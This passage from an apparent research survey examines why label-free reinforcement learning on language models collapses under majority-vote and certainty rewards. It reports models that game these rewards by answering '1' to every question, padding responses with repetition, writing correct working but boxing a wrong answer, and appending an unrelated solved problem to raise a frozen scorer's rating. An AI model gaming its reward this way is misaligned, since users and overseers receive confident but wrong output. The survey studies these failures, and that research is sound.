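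The share of rewards that matched an answer key's also fell. Growing agreement during training can cause this by itself, even if the vote picks the right answer just as often. In Zuo and colleagues' TTRL run on AIME 2024, for example, full agreement on the initial pseudo-labels would have cut the share of correct rewards from 92% to 37%.

He et al. tried to prevent collapse under five different rewards by varying the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size (how much data goes into each parameter update), the KL penalty and the number of rollouts. Nearly every run eventually got worse. When they combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the problems. They suggest that collapse may be a fundamental limitation rather than an engineering problem.

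That conclusion rests mainly on one base model of 1.7 billion parameters. When Zhang and colleagues trained base models with certainty rewards in *No Free Lunch*, most improved for about 20 steps and then declined. A Qwen2.5-Math model kept improving until training ended, though it might have declined in a longer run.

A model specialised in mathematics can still collapse. Shafayat and colleagues trained the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO with a majority-vote reward. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell abruptly, just as the vote reward jumped and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. With ground-truth training, accuracy kept improving slowly past that point. Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on the same problems.

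Step counts from different papers are hard to compare. One step covers 16 problems in Shafayat and colleagues' runs and 128 in Zhang and colleagues', so 600 steps in the first cover 9,600 problems and 20 steps in the second cover 2,560.

### Very short answers and endless repetition

He and colleagues also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model with each of the five rewards, using settings tuned separately for each, and found that the rewards failed in different ways.

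Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. He et al. expect that correcting for length, such as by using the average log-probability, would reduce this bias.

However, the average log-probability is the trajectory entropy reward, and their runs with that reward failed in another way. Under both trajectory entropy and token entropy, the model padded its responses with repetitive text. Average entropy falls whenever the model adds tokens that are easier to predict than the ones it has already written, and the next word of a phrase it has repeated several times is very easy to predict.

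In the extreme case, Zhao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to lower its entropy, and it ended up writing the same character for every prompt. The average entropy of such a response is close to zero, so the model has hardly any reward left to gain.

Length-averaged rewards do not always lead to longer responses. Some of Zhang and colleagues' runs ended suddenly, with extremely large gradients and a drastic drop in response length.

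### Shrinking and padding in code

Jin and colleagues saw both shrinking and padding when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems. The model had already learned to reason at length before writing a program, and its responses averaged about 7,300 tokens at step 10. By step 100, the four certainty rewards had cut this average to between 731 and 1,049 tokens, compared with about 5,300 under ground-truth training. The responses also became more repetitive under the certainty rewards, as Jin and colleagues' repetition ratio rose from 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.030, compared with 0.002 under ground-truth training.

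All four rewards are averages over the response, so a response scores higher if it leaves out the uncertain parts, not simply if it is shorter. In a programming problem, the uncertain parts are probably those where the model is working out what to do. The table illustrates the effect with invented but plausible figures. It assumes an average token entropy of 0.3 for reasoning, 0.1 for the finished program and 0.01 for repeated text, and a maximum response length of 8,192 tokens, the limit that Jin and colleagues set.

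| Response | Length in tokens | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens of reasoning, then an 800-token program | 5,800 | 0.27 |
| The same, then repeated text up to the limit | 8,192 | 0.20 |
| The program alone | 800 | 0.10 |
| The program, then repeated text up to the limit | 8,192 | 0.02 |

Dropping the reasoning lowers average entropy more than padding does, and dropping it and then padding lowers the average most. This may explain what happened in Jin and colleagues' longer runs. With 16 rollouts per problem, three of the four rewards (token entropy, trajectory entropy and the top-two gap) ended with responses of about 8,000 tokens or more by steps 150 to 170, with almost zero entropy. If these runs also passed through the short stage, the model first stopped reasoning and then learned to pad. With 8 or 12 rollouts, the same three rewards ended with responses of roughly 950 to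 1,400 tokens. Self-certainty never reached the padding stage, and its responses were down to about 600 tokens at step 200.

The text changed much more than the score. With these three rewards, accuracy on LiveCodeBench peaked at between 14.9% and 16.6%, depending on the reward and the number of rollouts, and finished at between 12.5% and 14.1%. The problems the model could still solve presumably needed little reasoning. Much of the damage can therefore go unnoticed on a benchmark where the model starts with a low score.

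Larger models also collapsed. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's responses became shorter and more repetitive in much the same way under all four rewards. Qwen3-4B's responses shortened less evenly across rewards, remaining longer under self-certainty and token entropy than under the other two.

### Fewer second thoughts

To see which words disappear, Zhang and colleagues also counted transitional words, such as "but" and "wait", which a model uses to reconsider what it has just written, and "since" and "because", which it uses to give reasons. Earlier work had found that these words often appear where the next-token distribution has high entropy. This makes sense because a model that might write "wait" could usually have carried on instead. Training that lowers entropy should therefore make such words rarer.

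Over 80 steps of self-certainty training, the frequency of transitional words in responses to MATH500 problems fell from 0.054 to 0.034 for Qwen3-1.7B, from 0.053 to 0.044 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.007 to 0.003 for Qwen2.5-3B.

Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why accuracy rises and then falls. In their account, the untrained model is underconfident. It doubles back so often that it may reach the length limit before answering, so using fewer of these words helps. With more training, it becomes overconfident and commits to its first idea, even when that idea is wrong.

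In Qwen2.5-3B, the drop in transitional words does not match the timing of the drop in accuracy very well. Most of the drop in these words came in the first 20 steps, when their frequency fell from 0.007 to 0.004 and the number of correct answers on MATH500 barely changed. Over the next 20 steps the frequency fell only from 0.004 to 0.003, but the model lost 28 correct answers in the run for which Zhang and colleagues counted them. Losing these words may be a symptom of the narrowing distribution rather than the cause of the errors.

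The counts also lack a comparison with ground-truth training, which might have made the words rarer too. Jin and colleagues' code runs provide a similar comparison. The density of words associated with thinking and reasoning fell from 12.5 to between 4.2 and 5.3 with the certainty rewards, but only to 11.4 with real tests. The large drop therefore seems specific to the certainty rewards, at least for that model.

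### Slower failures

Self-certainty and majority voting degraded most slowly in He and colleagues' comparison. Neither collapsed within one pass over the training problems, and their pseudo-labels stayed more accurate than those of the other three rewards. He and colleagues argue that self-certainty is a less aggressive target than probability because it measures distance from the uniform distribution at each position. The majority-voting reward does not depend on how a response is worded.

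Self-certainty did much worse in other studies. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues trained several Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 mathematics or science problems, and self-certainty training collapsed in every setting. Even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which stayed stable on mathematics with a majority vote, collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty. On code, self-certainty ended with the lowest accuracy of the four certainty rewards in Jin and colleagues' main runs. Its slow decline in He and colleagues' experiment may therefore be specific to their model and training problems.

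Voting works better across these studies, but it can also fail. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, only the mathematics-specialised model reliably benefited from it. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its vote reward rose.

### One answer for every question

When voting does collapse, the model can end up giving the same answer to everything. Shafayat and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses after 1,200 training steps on DAPO. One problem was to count the positive perfect squares below 2,023 that are divisible by 5 (there are eight). Before training, the model worked through it step by step. After training, its whole response was the word "espionage", a dash and a box containing the number 1. It also answered 1 to every other prompt, surrounded by a few unrelated words or symbols.

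Shafayat and colleagues found that after collapse under voting, the text around the answer was close to random, with very high entropy. Certainty rewards have the opposite effect. Voting pushes the entropy of the answer towards zero but doesn't reward the rest of the response, so the wording can become less predictable while the answers become identical. In a study by He and colleagues, voting lowered the model's entropy faster than ground-truth training did, but they used a different model, and Shafayat and colleagues were describing responses after the collapse. Low entropy is therefore an unreliable sign of collapse under voting.

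Random text may also have had a practical advantage. Shafayat and colleagues limited responses to 3,072 tokens, and some of the untrained model's solutions reached that limit before giving an answer, so they could not match the majority answer. A response with only one word and a boxed answer is short enough to avoid this problem.

The reasoning does not always disappear. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with a majority vote among 16 responses. Accuracy improved for a while and then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, they looked at two responses:

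- One problem asked how to prepare a sucrose solution of a given concentration with 100 grams of water. The model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0.
- The other asked for the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a constant torque τ₀ against a resistance proportional to its speed, with constant k. The model correctly derived τ₀/k, then gave its final answer as 0.

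Both responses earned the full reward of 1 because every rollout had answered 0. The model could still solve these problems, and someone who read only the working would have found nothing wrong. It is unclear why the reasoning survived here but not in Shafayat and colleagues' run. Once all the rollouts agree, their advantages are zero, so apart from any KL penalty, nothing pushes the model to change its text. It may have kept writing as it did when the answers became unanimous.

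Collapse occurs when the model starts giving the same answer to different questions. Near-total agreement on each question is not enough. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and tested it on the same problems, it settled on a single response to nearly every one, and accuracy stayed high.

### Why a constant answer earns the full reward

Under a majority vote, the average reward for a question is the share of rollouts that match the most common answer:

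average reward = number of rollouts with the most common answer / number of rollouts

The average reward is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if every rollout gives the same answer. A model that solves every problem reliably reaches this maximum, but so does a model that gives the same wrong answer in every rollout, or one that answers "1" to every question. EMPO's softer reward has the same maximum and the same problem. With an answer key, always answering "1" would be rewarded only on the few questions whose answer is 1.

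The objective therefore does not favour the correct solver over the constant answer, so the outcome depends on which is easier to learn. The model would have to become consistent on about 17,000 different problems to solve DAPO reliably, but it only has to learn one response to answer 1 every time. Shafayat and colleagues argue that continued training should be expected to end in a constant answer, especially when that is easier to learn than the task.

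Votes on hard questions could start the habit. Suppose the model usually can't solve a problem, and 32 rollouts give mostly different answers. Small numbers such as 0 and 1 are common answers in mathematics, so perhaps four rollouts say 1 and no other answer appears more than three times. The vote makes 1 the pseudo-label, and GRPO gives those four rollouts an advantage of +2.65 each and the others −0.38 each. Because all questions share the same parameters, the update can also make 1 a little more likely on other questions, and it then wins more votes on the hard ones. On questions that the model usually gets right, the vote rewards the correct answer and counters the habit, so the mix of questions affects whether the habit spreads.

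A model can also earn high certainty rewards while ignoring the prompt. The token entropy and trajectory entropy rewards have a maximum of zero, and the probability of a response has a maximum of 1. A model reaches all three maximums by writing the same text with complete certainty for every prompt. The single repeated character in Zhao and colleagues' experiment comes close to this. Self-certainty has no maximum, but it also doesn't depend on whether the text answers the question.

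### The same course in image classifiers

This pattern appeared in image classifiers adapted to new data before anyone trained language models this way. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested Tent and other adaptation methods on long streams of images whose distortions, such as noise and blur, gradually changed. All but one eventually did worse than the same classifier with no adaptation, and the failures included methods designed to resist collapse.

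*The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) looked for the reason in the classifier's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent images. In the early steps, entropy minimisation moves the embeddings of the new images closer to those of the training images, and accuracy rises. After many steps, it moves them far away, and accuracy falls.

A classifier also has a degenerate solution, since assigning every image to the same class with complete certainty gives zero entropy. A language model has more ways to fail because it can also shorten or pad its output, while a classifier makes only one prediction per image. These classifiers were adapted by minimising a loss directly, without sampled responses or GRPO, yet they also improved and then declined. This suggests that the problem lies more in the objective than in the reinforcement learning algorithm.

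## What decides whether and when training collapses?

A constant answer earns the full reward in every majority-vote run, yet some models collapse within 20 steps and others train for hundreds of steps without harm. Researchers have attributed these differences to wrong pseudo-labels, the starting model, the size and difficulty of the training set, and the training settings. Most of their experiments use majority-vote rewards and models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and nearly all use mathematics problems.

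### Wrong pseudo-labels

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested the effect of wrong labels by removing them. They trained base Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Microsoft's Phi4-mini-instruct, on two passes over DAPO. They trained each model once with an answer key, once with majority-vote pseudo-labels, and once with majority-vote pseudo-labels but zero weight on any question whose pseudo-label was wrong according to the answer key.

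With plain voting, accuracy rose and then fell sharply. The share of correct pseudo-labels was already declining before that fall. Performance stayed stable with masking. The same pattern appeared on logic puzzles. Wang and colleagues conclude that wrong labels, which reinforce themselves from one vote to the next, are the main cause of collapse.

The masking result is not very surprising, because a correct majority vote gives every rollout the same reward as an answer key would. Masked training is therefore ground-truth training on the questions the majority vote already gets right, and it never rewards a wrong answer. The early fall in label accuracy may be the start of the collapse rather than its cause, since the accuracy of a model's votes is one measure of how good the model is.

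Some wrong labels do more damage than others. Wang and colleagues measure the damage by comparing a question's GRPO advantages under the answer key with those under the vote:

corrective advantage gap = √(sum over rollouts of (advantage under the key − advantage under the vote)²)

For the earlier example, in which five of eight rollouts answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 9, the gap depends on the correct answer:

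| Correct answer | Gap |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0 |
| 15 | 5.28 |
| 9 | 4.88 |
| Another number | 2.83 |

The gap is largest when some rollouts had the right answer but lost the vote, because the update then punishes them. With eight rollouts, the gap is always above 4 in such cases and never above 2.83 when no rollout was right. Wang and colleagues could correct only a limited number of wrong labels, and correcting those with the largest gaps raised accuracy the most. Training still collapsed when they instead chose labels at random, by how scattered the answers were, or by how improbable the responses were. This suggests that outvoted right answers cause much of the harm, although correcting those labels also gives the model useful examples.

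Wrong labels do not always lead to collapse. Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the correct labels on 2,048 training problems with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of labels wrong, most models did almost as well as with clean labels. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with as many as 70% wrong. Llama models on the same subjects, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse when 50% or more were wrong. Similarly, He and colleagues saw no collapse on their 32 problems with almost entirely wrong votes.

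Rahman and colleagues used fixed labels, which could not deteriorate along with the model. Shafayat and colleagues found that training was much more stable when the votes came from the untrained model instead of the current one. Training still collapsed when He and colleagues froze both the votes and the rollouts, but that run reused the same responses for 1,024 updates. These results suggest that the feedback from model to label matters more than the initial error rate.

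Training can also collapse when the labels are correct. In Wang and colleagues' runs, Phi4-mini-instruct tended to collapse when it trained with the answer key but without a KL penalty.

### The starting model

He et al. trained 11 Qwen and Llama models on DAPO with a majority vote. The table shows eight, which differ mainly in their prior training.

| Starting model | Earlier training | Outcome |
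|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Base model | Rewards almost all wrong by step 200 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | General instruction tuning | Rollouts in full agreement by step 180 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Extra mathematics pretraining | Stable |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fine-tuning on reasoning examples | Stable, with over 80% of rewards correct |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base model | Collapsed by step 40 |
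| OctoThinker-8B | Extra mathematics pretraining | Collapsed later than the base model |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Supervised fine-tuning | Improved at first, then collapsed |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General instruction tuning | Collapsed last of the four Llama models |

"Stable" here means that a model did not collapse during one pass over the DAPO dataset, or about 270 steps, so these models might have collapsed later. Instruction tuning delayed collapse more than any other training in the Llama family but hardly delayed it in the Qwen family, so it is a poor predictor of when a model will collapse.

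Smaller models lasted longer than larger ones before collapsing, though the evidence is only two pairs of models. Qwen3-1.7B-Base outlasted Qwen3-4B-Base, and the 3-billion-parameter OctoThinker model outlasted the 8-billion-parameter one by about 40 steps. He and colleagues suggest that larger models adapt more readily to noisy rewards. Jin and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B held up better on code than their smaller model did, but they used certainty rewards.

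A good starting model does not prevent collapse under every reward. The distilled model that stayed stable in He and colleagues' experiment was also the smaller model in Jin and colleagues' study. When it trained on code with certainty rewards there, its responses lost most of their reasoning within 100 steps.

The Qwen and Llama families differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show which part of a model's history matters. Rahman and colleagues instead varied the history of one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Base. They gave one copy extra pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned both copies on 43,500 mathematics problems, using either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions, and trained the resulting models with a majority-vote reward.

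The copy with extra pretraining and reasoning traces improved the most. The copy with reasoning traces but no extra pretraining improved modestly, and copies fine-tuned on solutions alone failed with or without the extra pretraining. The developers' own instruction-tuned version stayed flat or got worse. All the models had the same architecture, so this is good evidence that prior training in reasoning helps a model learn from its own votes.

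Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to faithfulness, meaning whether the steps of a response justify its final answer. They trained several models on eight mathematics problems with an answer key. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its highest training reward after 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302. A language model judged that the reasoning often did not support Llama's correct answers, so Llama had apparently memorised them. Llama also fitted wrong labels almost as quickly as right ones.

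The explanation is plausible because a model that can attach any answer to any derivation could match the vote without getting better at solving problems. But the fine-tuning presumably improved the model's mathematics as well as its faithfulness, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

### Does initial entropy predict the outcome?

Zhang and colleagues proposed a simpler predictor, the entropy of the model's next-token distributions before training. In their experiments with certainty rewards, base models with high entropy improved and instruction-tuned models with low entropy did not. To test the idea, they blended the parameters of a base model with those of its instruction-tuned version:

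blended parameters = r × instruction-tuned parameters + (1 − r) × base parameters

They then trained each blend with a self-certainty reward and tracked its average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks.

| Share of instruction-tuned model (r) | Initial entropy | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.812 | Clear gain |
| 0.05 | 0.828 | Clear gain |
| 0.10 | 0.709 | Clear gain |
| 0.15 | 0.489 | Clear gain |
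| 0.20 | 0.436 | Little or no gain |
| 1 | 0.377 | Little or no gain |

The gains stop somewhere between an entropy of 0.489 and 0.436, a narrow range for such a large change in outcome. Blending also changes more than entropy, because the instruction-tuned model already follows instructions and formats its answers well. Zhang and colleagues traced most of the early gain in Qwen2.5-3B to formatting, so high entropy may simply indicate that a model still has formatting to learn.

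Models with strong knowledge of the subject, such as Qwen2.5-Math, are a reported exception. They keep improving as their entropy falls, which has been attributed to their ability to reason well with fewer words like "but" and "wait".

He and colleagues object that entropy cannot predict how well a model will train. In their comparison, the base models of both families started with higher entropy than the fine-tuned versions, yet received a smaller share of correct rewards and collapsed sooner. He and colleagues therefore think that falling entropy results from sharpening and does not determine the outcome. Rahman and colleagues' results offer some support, since Llama's responses were more varied in meaning than Qwen's throughout training, but Llama still did worse.

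However, Zhang and colleagues measured whether a model improves at all, while He and colleagues measured how long it trains before collapsing. A base model with poor formatting could gain a lot in the first 20 steps and still collapse before other models. He and colleagues' results are good evidence against using entropy to forecast collapse, but they do not refute the claim that low-entropy models have less to gain.

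### The number of training questions

Training on fewer questions is less likely to collapse, at least with a majority vote. He and colleagues drew random subsets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems from DAPO and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each for 600 steps. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, training never collapsed on 32 problems and always collapsed on 512.

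Every run took 600 steps of 32 questions each, so it processed 19,200 questions, counting repeats. The model saw the smallest set 600 times and the largest just over once. Since every run had the same number of steps, the difference cannot come from longer training. He and colleagues also trained for one pass over each of four datasets of 8,000 to 56,000 problems and found collapse only on the two largest. That comparison is weaker because the larger datasets also meant more steps.

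Test-time training inherently uses small training sets. When He and colleagues trained the same model on the 40 AMC problems they would test it on, its accuracy rose and then levelled off. The model also improved on AIME 2024, which it had not trained on. When they trained it on the full DAPO set with the same batch size, it improved and then collapsed.

He and colleagues attribute this to how far the model drifts from its starting point. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence between the trained and original models was only 0.057, and on 512 problems it was about twice that. They argue that a model can learn the answers to a few problems through small, local changes, while a large set forces changes that affect everything it does. The measurement fits this account but does not prove it, because any collapsed model must have drifted from its starting point, so the larger drift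 could be a result of collapse.

Shafayat and colleagues explain that the drift would stop on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 because the rollouts soon agreed on nearly every question, and unanimous votes produce no updates. A large training set keeps supplying new questions on which the rollouts still disagree, so training keeps pushing them to agree.

These explanations are compatible, because a model can reach full agreement on 32 questions by memorising the answers, but not on 16,000 questions that it sees about once each.

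If vanishing updates protect small training sets from collapse, certainty rewards should offer less protection, because certainty scores almost never tie and so the updates continue. Jin and colleagues saw something close to this when they trained and tested their 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 279 LiveCodeBench problems. Responses still shortened sharply, though at around step 70, later than in the main runs. Self-certainty training lowered accuracy on those problems from 16% to 10%, while token entropy training kept it at about 14%. The set size could also explain the result, since 279 lies between He and colleagues' largest safe set and their smallest unsafe one.

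The safe limit of 128 problems may not hold for other models. He and colleagues found it with one 1.7-billion-parameter model over 600 steps, and they tested nothing between 128 and 512.

### The difficulty of the questions

Shafayat and colleagues suspected that hard questions bring on collapse sooner by making a constant answer the easier way to agree. Qwen2.5-Math-7B peaked on DAPO before completing one pass through the dataset, but on the easier MATH problems it collapsed only after more than two passes over 12,000 questions.

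To test this, they kept only the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems. They measured difficulty either by how often the untrained model was right, which requires an answer key, or by how many rollouts agreed with the most common answer, which does not. With either selection, the model trained for three passes, or roughly 1,090 steps, without collapsing, and was about as accurate on new questions as a model trained with ground truth on the full set.

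A set of 5,800 problems is far larger than the one on which He and colleagues' model collapsed, so size alone does not determine whether training collapses. Difficulty is probably not fully separate from label accuracy as a cause, because the majority answer is more often right on easy questions, which gives the easiest third fewer wrong labels. Questions on which the rollouts already agree also produce smaller updates or none, which would slow any drift. The experiment shows that selecting easy questions helps, but not which of these effects is responsible.

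### Training settings

He et al. varied four settings under a majority vote, and Jin et al. varied three of those four under certainty rewards on code. The settings affected when training collapsed much more than whether it did.

**Mini-batch size.** He and colleagues used 64 questions per step. Training was most stable with a mini-batch of 64, which meant one update per step. With a mini-batch of 1, the model made 64 updates per step and collapsed within 20 steps. He and colleagues blame stale rewards, because later updates in a step use votes from a model that has since changed. The number of updates may matter just as much, since 20 steps of 64 updates make 1,280 updates, and their most stable configuration collapsed after about 1,000. When Jin and colleagues reused each batch three times, final accuracy under the token entropy reward similarly fell from 13.9% to 8.3%.

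Unlike the other rewards in He and colleagues' runs, self-certainty was little affected by mini-batch size and the number of rollouts, but it also improved the model less.

**Number of rollouts.** More rollouts make a vote more reliable, but they also speed up collapse. In He and colleagues' runs, the model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts and within 220 with 16, but did not collapse during the whole pass with eight or fewer. They reason that a larger group reinforces the majority answer more strongly. Another likely reason is that larger groups are less often unanimous, so they keep producing updates for longer. If a model gives its most common answer 95% of the time, eight rollouts all agree 66% of the time and 32 rollouts 19% of the time.

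Jin and colleagues also report that self-certainty training collapses faster with more rollouts. It ended at 9.3% with 16 rollouts, against 14.2% with 12 and 14.6% with eight. But the run with 16 rollouts lasted 200 steps and the others only 70 and 80, so much of this gap may come from the longer training. Ground-truth training was equally stable with 8, 12 or 16 rollouts.

**Temperature.** The two studies disagree about sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random when it is higher. In He and colleagues' runs, a temperature of 1.2 delayed collapse for majority voting and for three of the four certainty rewards. Self-certainty did better at 1.0. In Jin and colleagues' code experiments, 1.2 ended worse than 0.8 with every reward:

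| Reward | Temperature 0.8: peak, final | Temperature 1.2: peak, final |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1%, 12.8% | 15.8%, 11.0% |
| Token entropy | 15.9%, 12.8% | 15.2%, 11.7% |
| Trajectory entropy | 15.2%, 12.9% | 15.6%, 12.1% |
| Top-two gap | 15.6%, 13.4% | 15.6%, 11.8% |

Jin and colleagues still recommend high temperatures for short runs, but the peaks offer little support for this. The higher temperature gave a higher peak with only two of the four rewards, each time by less than one point, which is about three of the benchmark's 279 problems.

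**KL penalty.** Penalising drift from the starting model does little to prevent collapse at the usual coefficient of 0.005. Under a majority vote, the penalty delayed collapse by about 40 steps and made training less steady. He and colleagues found that it prevented collapse only for self-certainty. On code, it slightly raised final accuracy for training on trajectory entropy (13.9% to 14.2%) and the top-two gap (13.3% to 14.1%), but lowered it for token entropy (13.9% to 12.7%). The weak effect agrees with the formula for the ideal update, in which a coefficient this small barely limits sharpening.

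### Using collapse to choose a model

If stronger starting models collapse later, the time to collapse could show which models are worth training. He et al. propose a measure of this called Model Collapse Step. They train each candidate with majority-vote rewards and record the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of rollouts that get the same reward from the vote as they would from an answer key.

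Scattered wrong answers still correctly get a reward of 0, so reward accuracy can approach zero only very late in collapse, when nearly all the rollouts agree on a wrong answer to nearly every question. He and colleagues' cost calculation uses 32 questions per step with eight rollouts each, so at this stage at most two of the 256 rewards can be correct.

The collapse step was compared with the ground-truth gain in seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. The ground-truth gain is the improvement on AIME 2024 after one pass of training on DAPO with an answer key. Models that took longer to collapse gained more from ground-truth training. The collapse step predicted these gains at least as well as a common alternative, which compares the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is right with the chance that a single attempt is. The alternative also fails on multiple-choice questions,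 because repeated guessing will eventually hit the right option.

Measuring the Model Collapse Step takes less compute than running the ground-truth training. He and colleagues sped it up further with a mini-batch of 1, which hastens collapse while roughly preserving the ranking of the models. The seven models then collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195, for a total of 662 steps. They estimate that this takes 1.19 billion tokens, while ground-truth training of all seven takes 6.66 billion, or 5.6 times as many.

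He and colleagues list the measure as needing no ground truth. Training needs none, but finding the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% requires an answer key. Full agreement among the rollouts would be a label-free signal of collapse, but a model that solves every question would also produce it.

Seven models are also a small sample, and their collapse steps form two groups, three at or below 22 and four at or above 112. A strong correlation could come mostly from the gap between these groups. The measure would then separate weak candidates from strong ones but help little in choosing among the strong ones. The gains it predicts are also noisy, because AIME 2024 has only 30 questions.

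## Does rewarding confidence inflate it, and what happens to calibration?

Label-free training inflates confidence. Models rewarded for certainty become more certain of their wrong answers as well as their right ones, and models rewarded for matching the majority vote of their own answers agree with themselves more often, whether or not the vote is correct. Studies disagree on whether confidence also predicts less well which answers are right. Ground-truth training makes models overconfident too, so some of the effect may come from reinforcement learning in general.

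### The incentive to be certain

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right about a question and can report any confidence from 0 to 1. If the reward equals the reported confidence, the best report is 1, and it would still be 1 if the chance of being right were 7%. The Brier score avoids this by comparing confidence with the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Turned into a reward, it is:

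Brier reward = 1 − (confidence − outcome)²

| Reported confidence | Reward equal to confidence | Average Brier reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

The average Brier reward is highest when the reported confidence equals the true chance of being right. But computing it requires an answer key to check whether the answer is right. A majority-vote pseudo-label can't replace the key, because the majority answer always matches it. That answer would always be scored as correct, so the reward for it would be highest at a confidence of 1.

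The rewards in this field affect confidence less directly than a reward for reported confidence would, because GRPO only compares a question's rollouts with one another. But none of them gives a model more reward for being less certain of a wrong answer, so nothing in the reward pushes confidence back down.

### One hundred questions

Training can improve accuracy and damage calibration at the same time. For example, suppose a model's most common answer makes up 60% of its samples on each of 100 questions. That answer is right on 70 of the questions. On the other 30, the right answer makes up 20% of the samples.

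Before training, a single sample is right 48% of the time (60% on the 70 questions and 20% on the other 30). The model is also slightly underconfident, since its most common answer makes up 60% of its samples but is right 70% of the time. The table shows the results of the ideal majority-vote update with β = 1, assuming the most common answer to each question never changes.

| Ideal updates | Frequency of the most common answer | How often it is right | Gap | Accuracy of a single sample |
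|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 70% | 10 points too low | 48% |
| 1 | 80% | 70% | 10 points too high | 59% |
| 2 | 92% | 70% | 22 points too high | 65% |
| Many | 100% | 70% | 30 points too high | 70% |

Training helps someone who reads one answer per question a lot, but it hurts someone who uses answer frequency to decide which answers to trust, because the model's samples now agree fully on every question and 30 of the answers are wrong. Calibration improves briefly during the first update, as the frequency passes 70%, so a measurement early in training could show better calibration and a later one much worse.

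Discrimination can also get worse. Suppose the frequency of the most common answer had been 66% on the 70 questions where it was right and 46% on the other 30, which still averages 60%. The AUROC would start at 1, since every right answer would have a higher frequency than every wrong one. After full sharpening, every answer would have a frequency of 100%, so all the pairs would be tied and the AUROC would be 0.5.

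A collapsed model is the extreme case. Shafayat and colleagues' model answered 1 to every question, so its answer frequency was practically 100%, but it was right only when the correct answer was 1.

### Certainty that rises as accuracy falls

Certainty rewards can produce the same gap. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor's reward on MATH. Between steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty in the training batches rose from 55.0 to 61.5, while accuracy on the MATH test problems fell from 73.4% to zero. Accuracy also fell to zero for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, though its self-certainty rose only from 33.3 to 36.0 between steps 20 and 40. In another Intuitor run in the study, accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 62.7%.

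Lu and colleagues use a toy model to prove that accuracy can rise and then fall while a model trains on self-certainty. Each response has two tokens, and the first decides whether the answer is right. The options for the first token are the right one, a common wrong one and a rare wrong one. They fix the second token's distribution so that it is least peaked after the common wrong option, more peaked after the right one and most peaked after the rare wrong one. Self-certainty therefore ranks the rare wrong option first and the right one second.

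Training moves probability towards the options with higher scores. In the table, θ is the model's only adjustable parameter and grows as training continues. The starting probabilities come from Lu and colleagues, and the later rows follow from their formulas.

| θ | Common wrong option | Right option | Rare wrong option | Average self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0.74 |
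| 1 | 58% | 37% | 5% | 0.67 |
| 2.19 | 24% | 52% | 24% | 1.03 |
| 4 | 2% | 25% | 73% | 2.10 |

At first, the right option gains at the expense of the common wrong one. Later, the rare wrong option becomes common enough to displace the right one. Average certainty keeps rising while accuracy falls.

Lu and colleagues designed the example to behave this way, and their proof covers infinitely small steps without a KL penalty. The example shows that this course is possible, but not how often it happens in real models. It still explains why an early gain in accuracy is weak evidence that certainty tracks correctness. For accuracy to rise at first, the right answer only has to score higher than the one the model currently favours, even if another answer scores higher still.

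Lu and colleagues give an example of a confident error. The model must add up the divisors of 284, excluding 284 itself, and then do the same with the total. The first total is 220, and the second, which is the answer, is 284. After 20 steps of Intuitor training, the model solved the problem with an average self-certainty of 93.7. After 115 steps, it calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142 but left 142 out of the list of divisors. It rechecked the list, made the same mistake, and continued with 78 instead of 220. This response was about 950 tokens longer than the correct one, and its self-certainty was higher, at 101.6.

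A model can also raise its average certainty by adding text unrelated to the question. Zhao and colleagues found this when they scored rollouts with a frozen copy of the base model instead of the model in training. After about 100 updates, the model had learned to append a second problem, already solved, to each answer. Such text is presumably easy to predict, which would raise the average. Responses grew much longer and validation accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the current model did the scoring, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that a score that changes along with the model prevents this exploitation.

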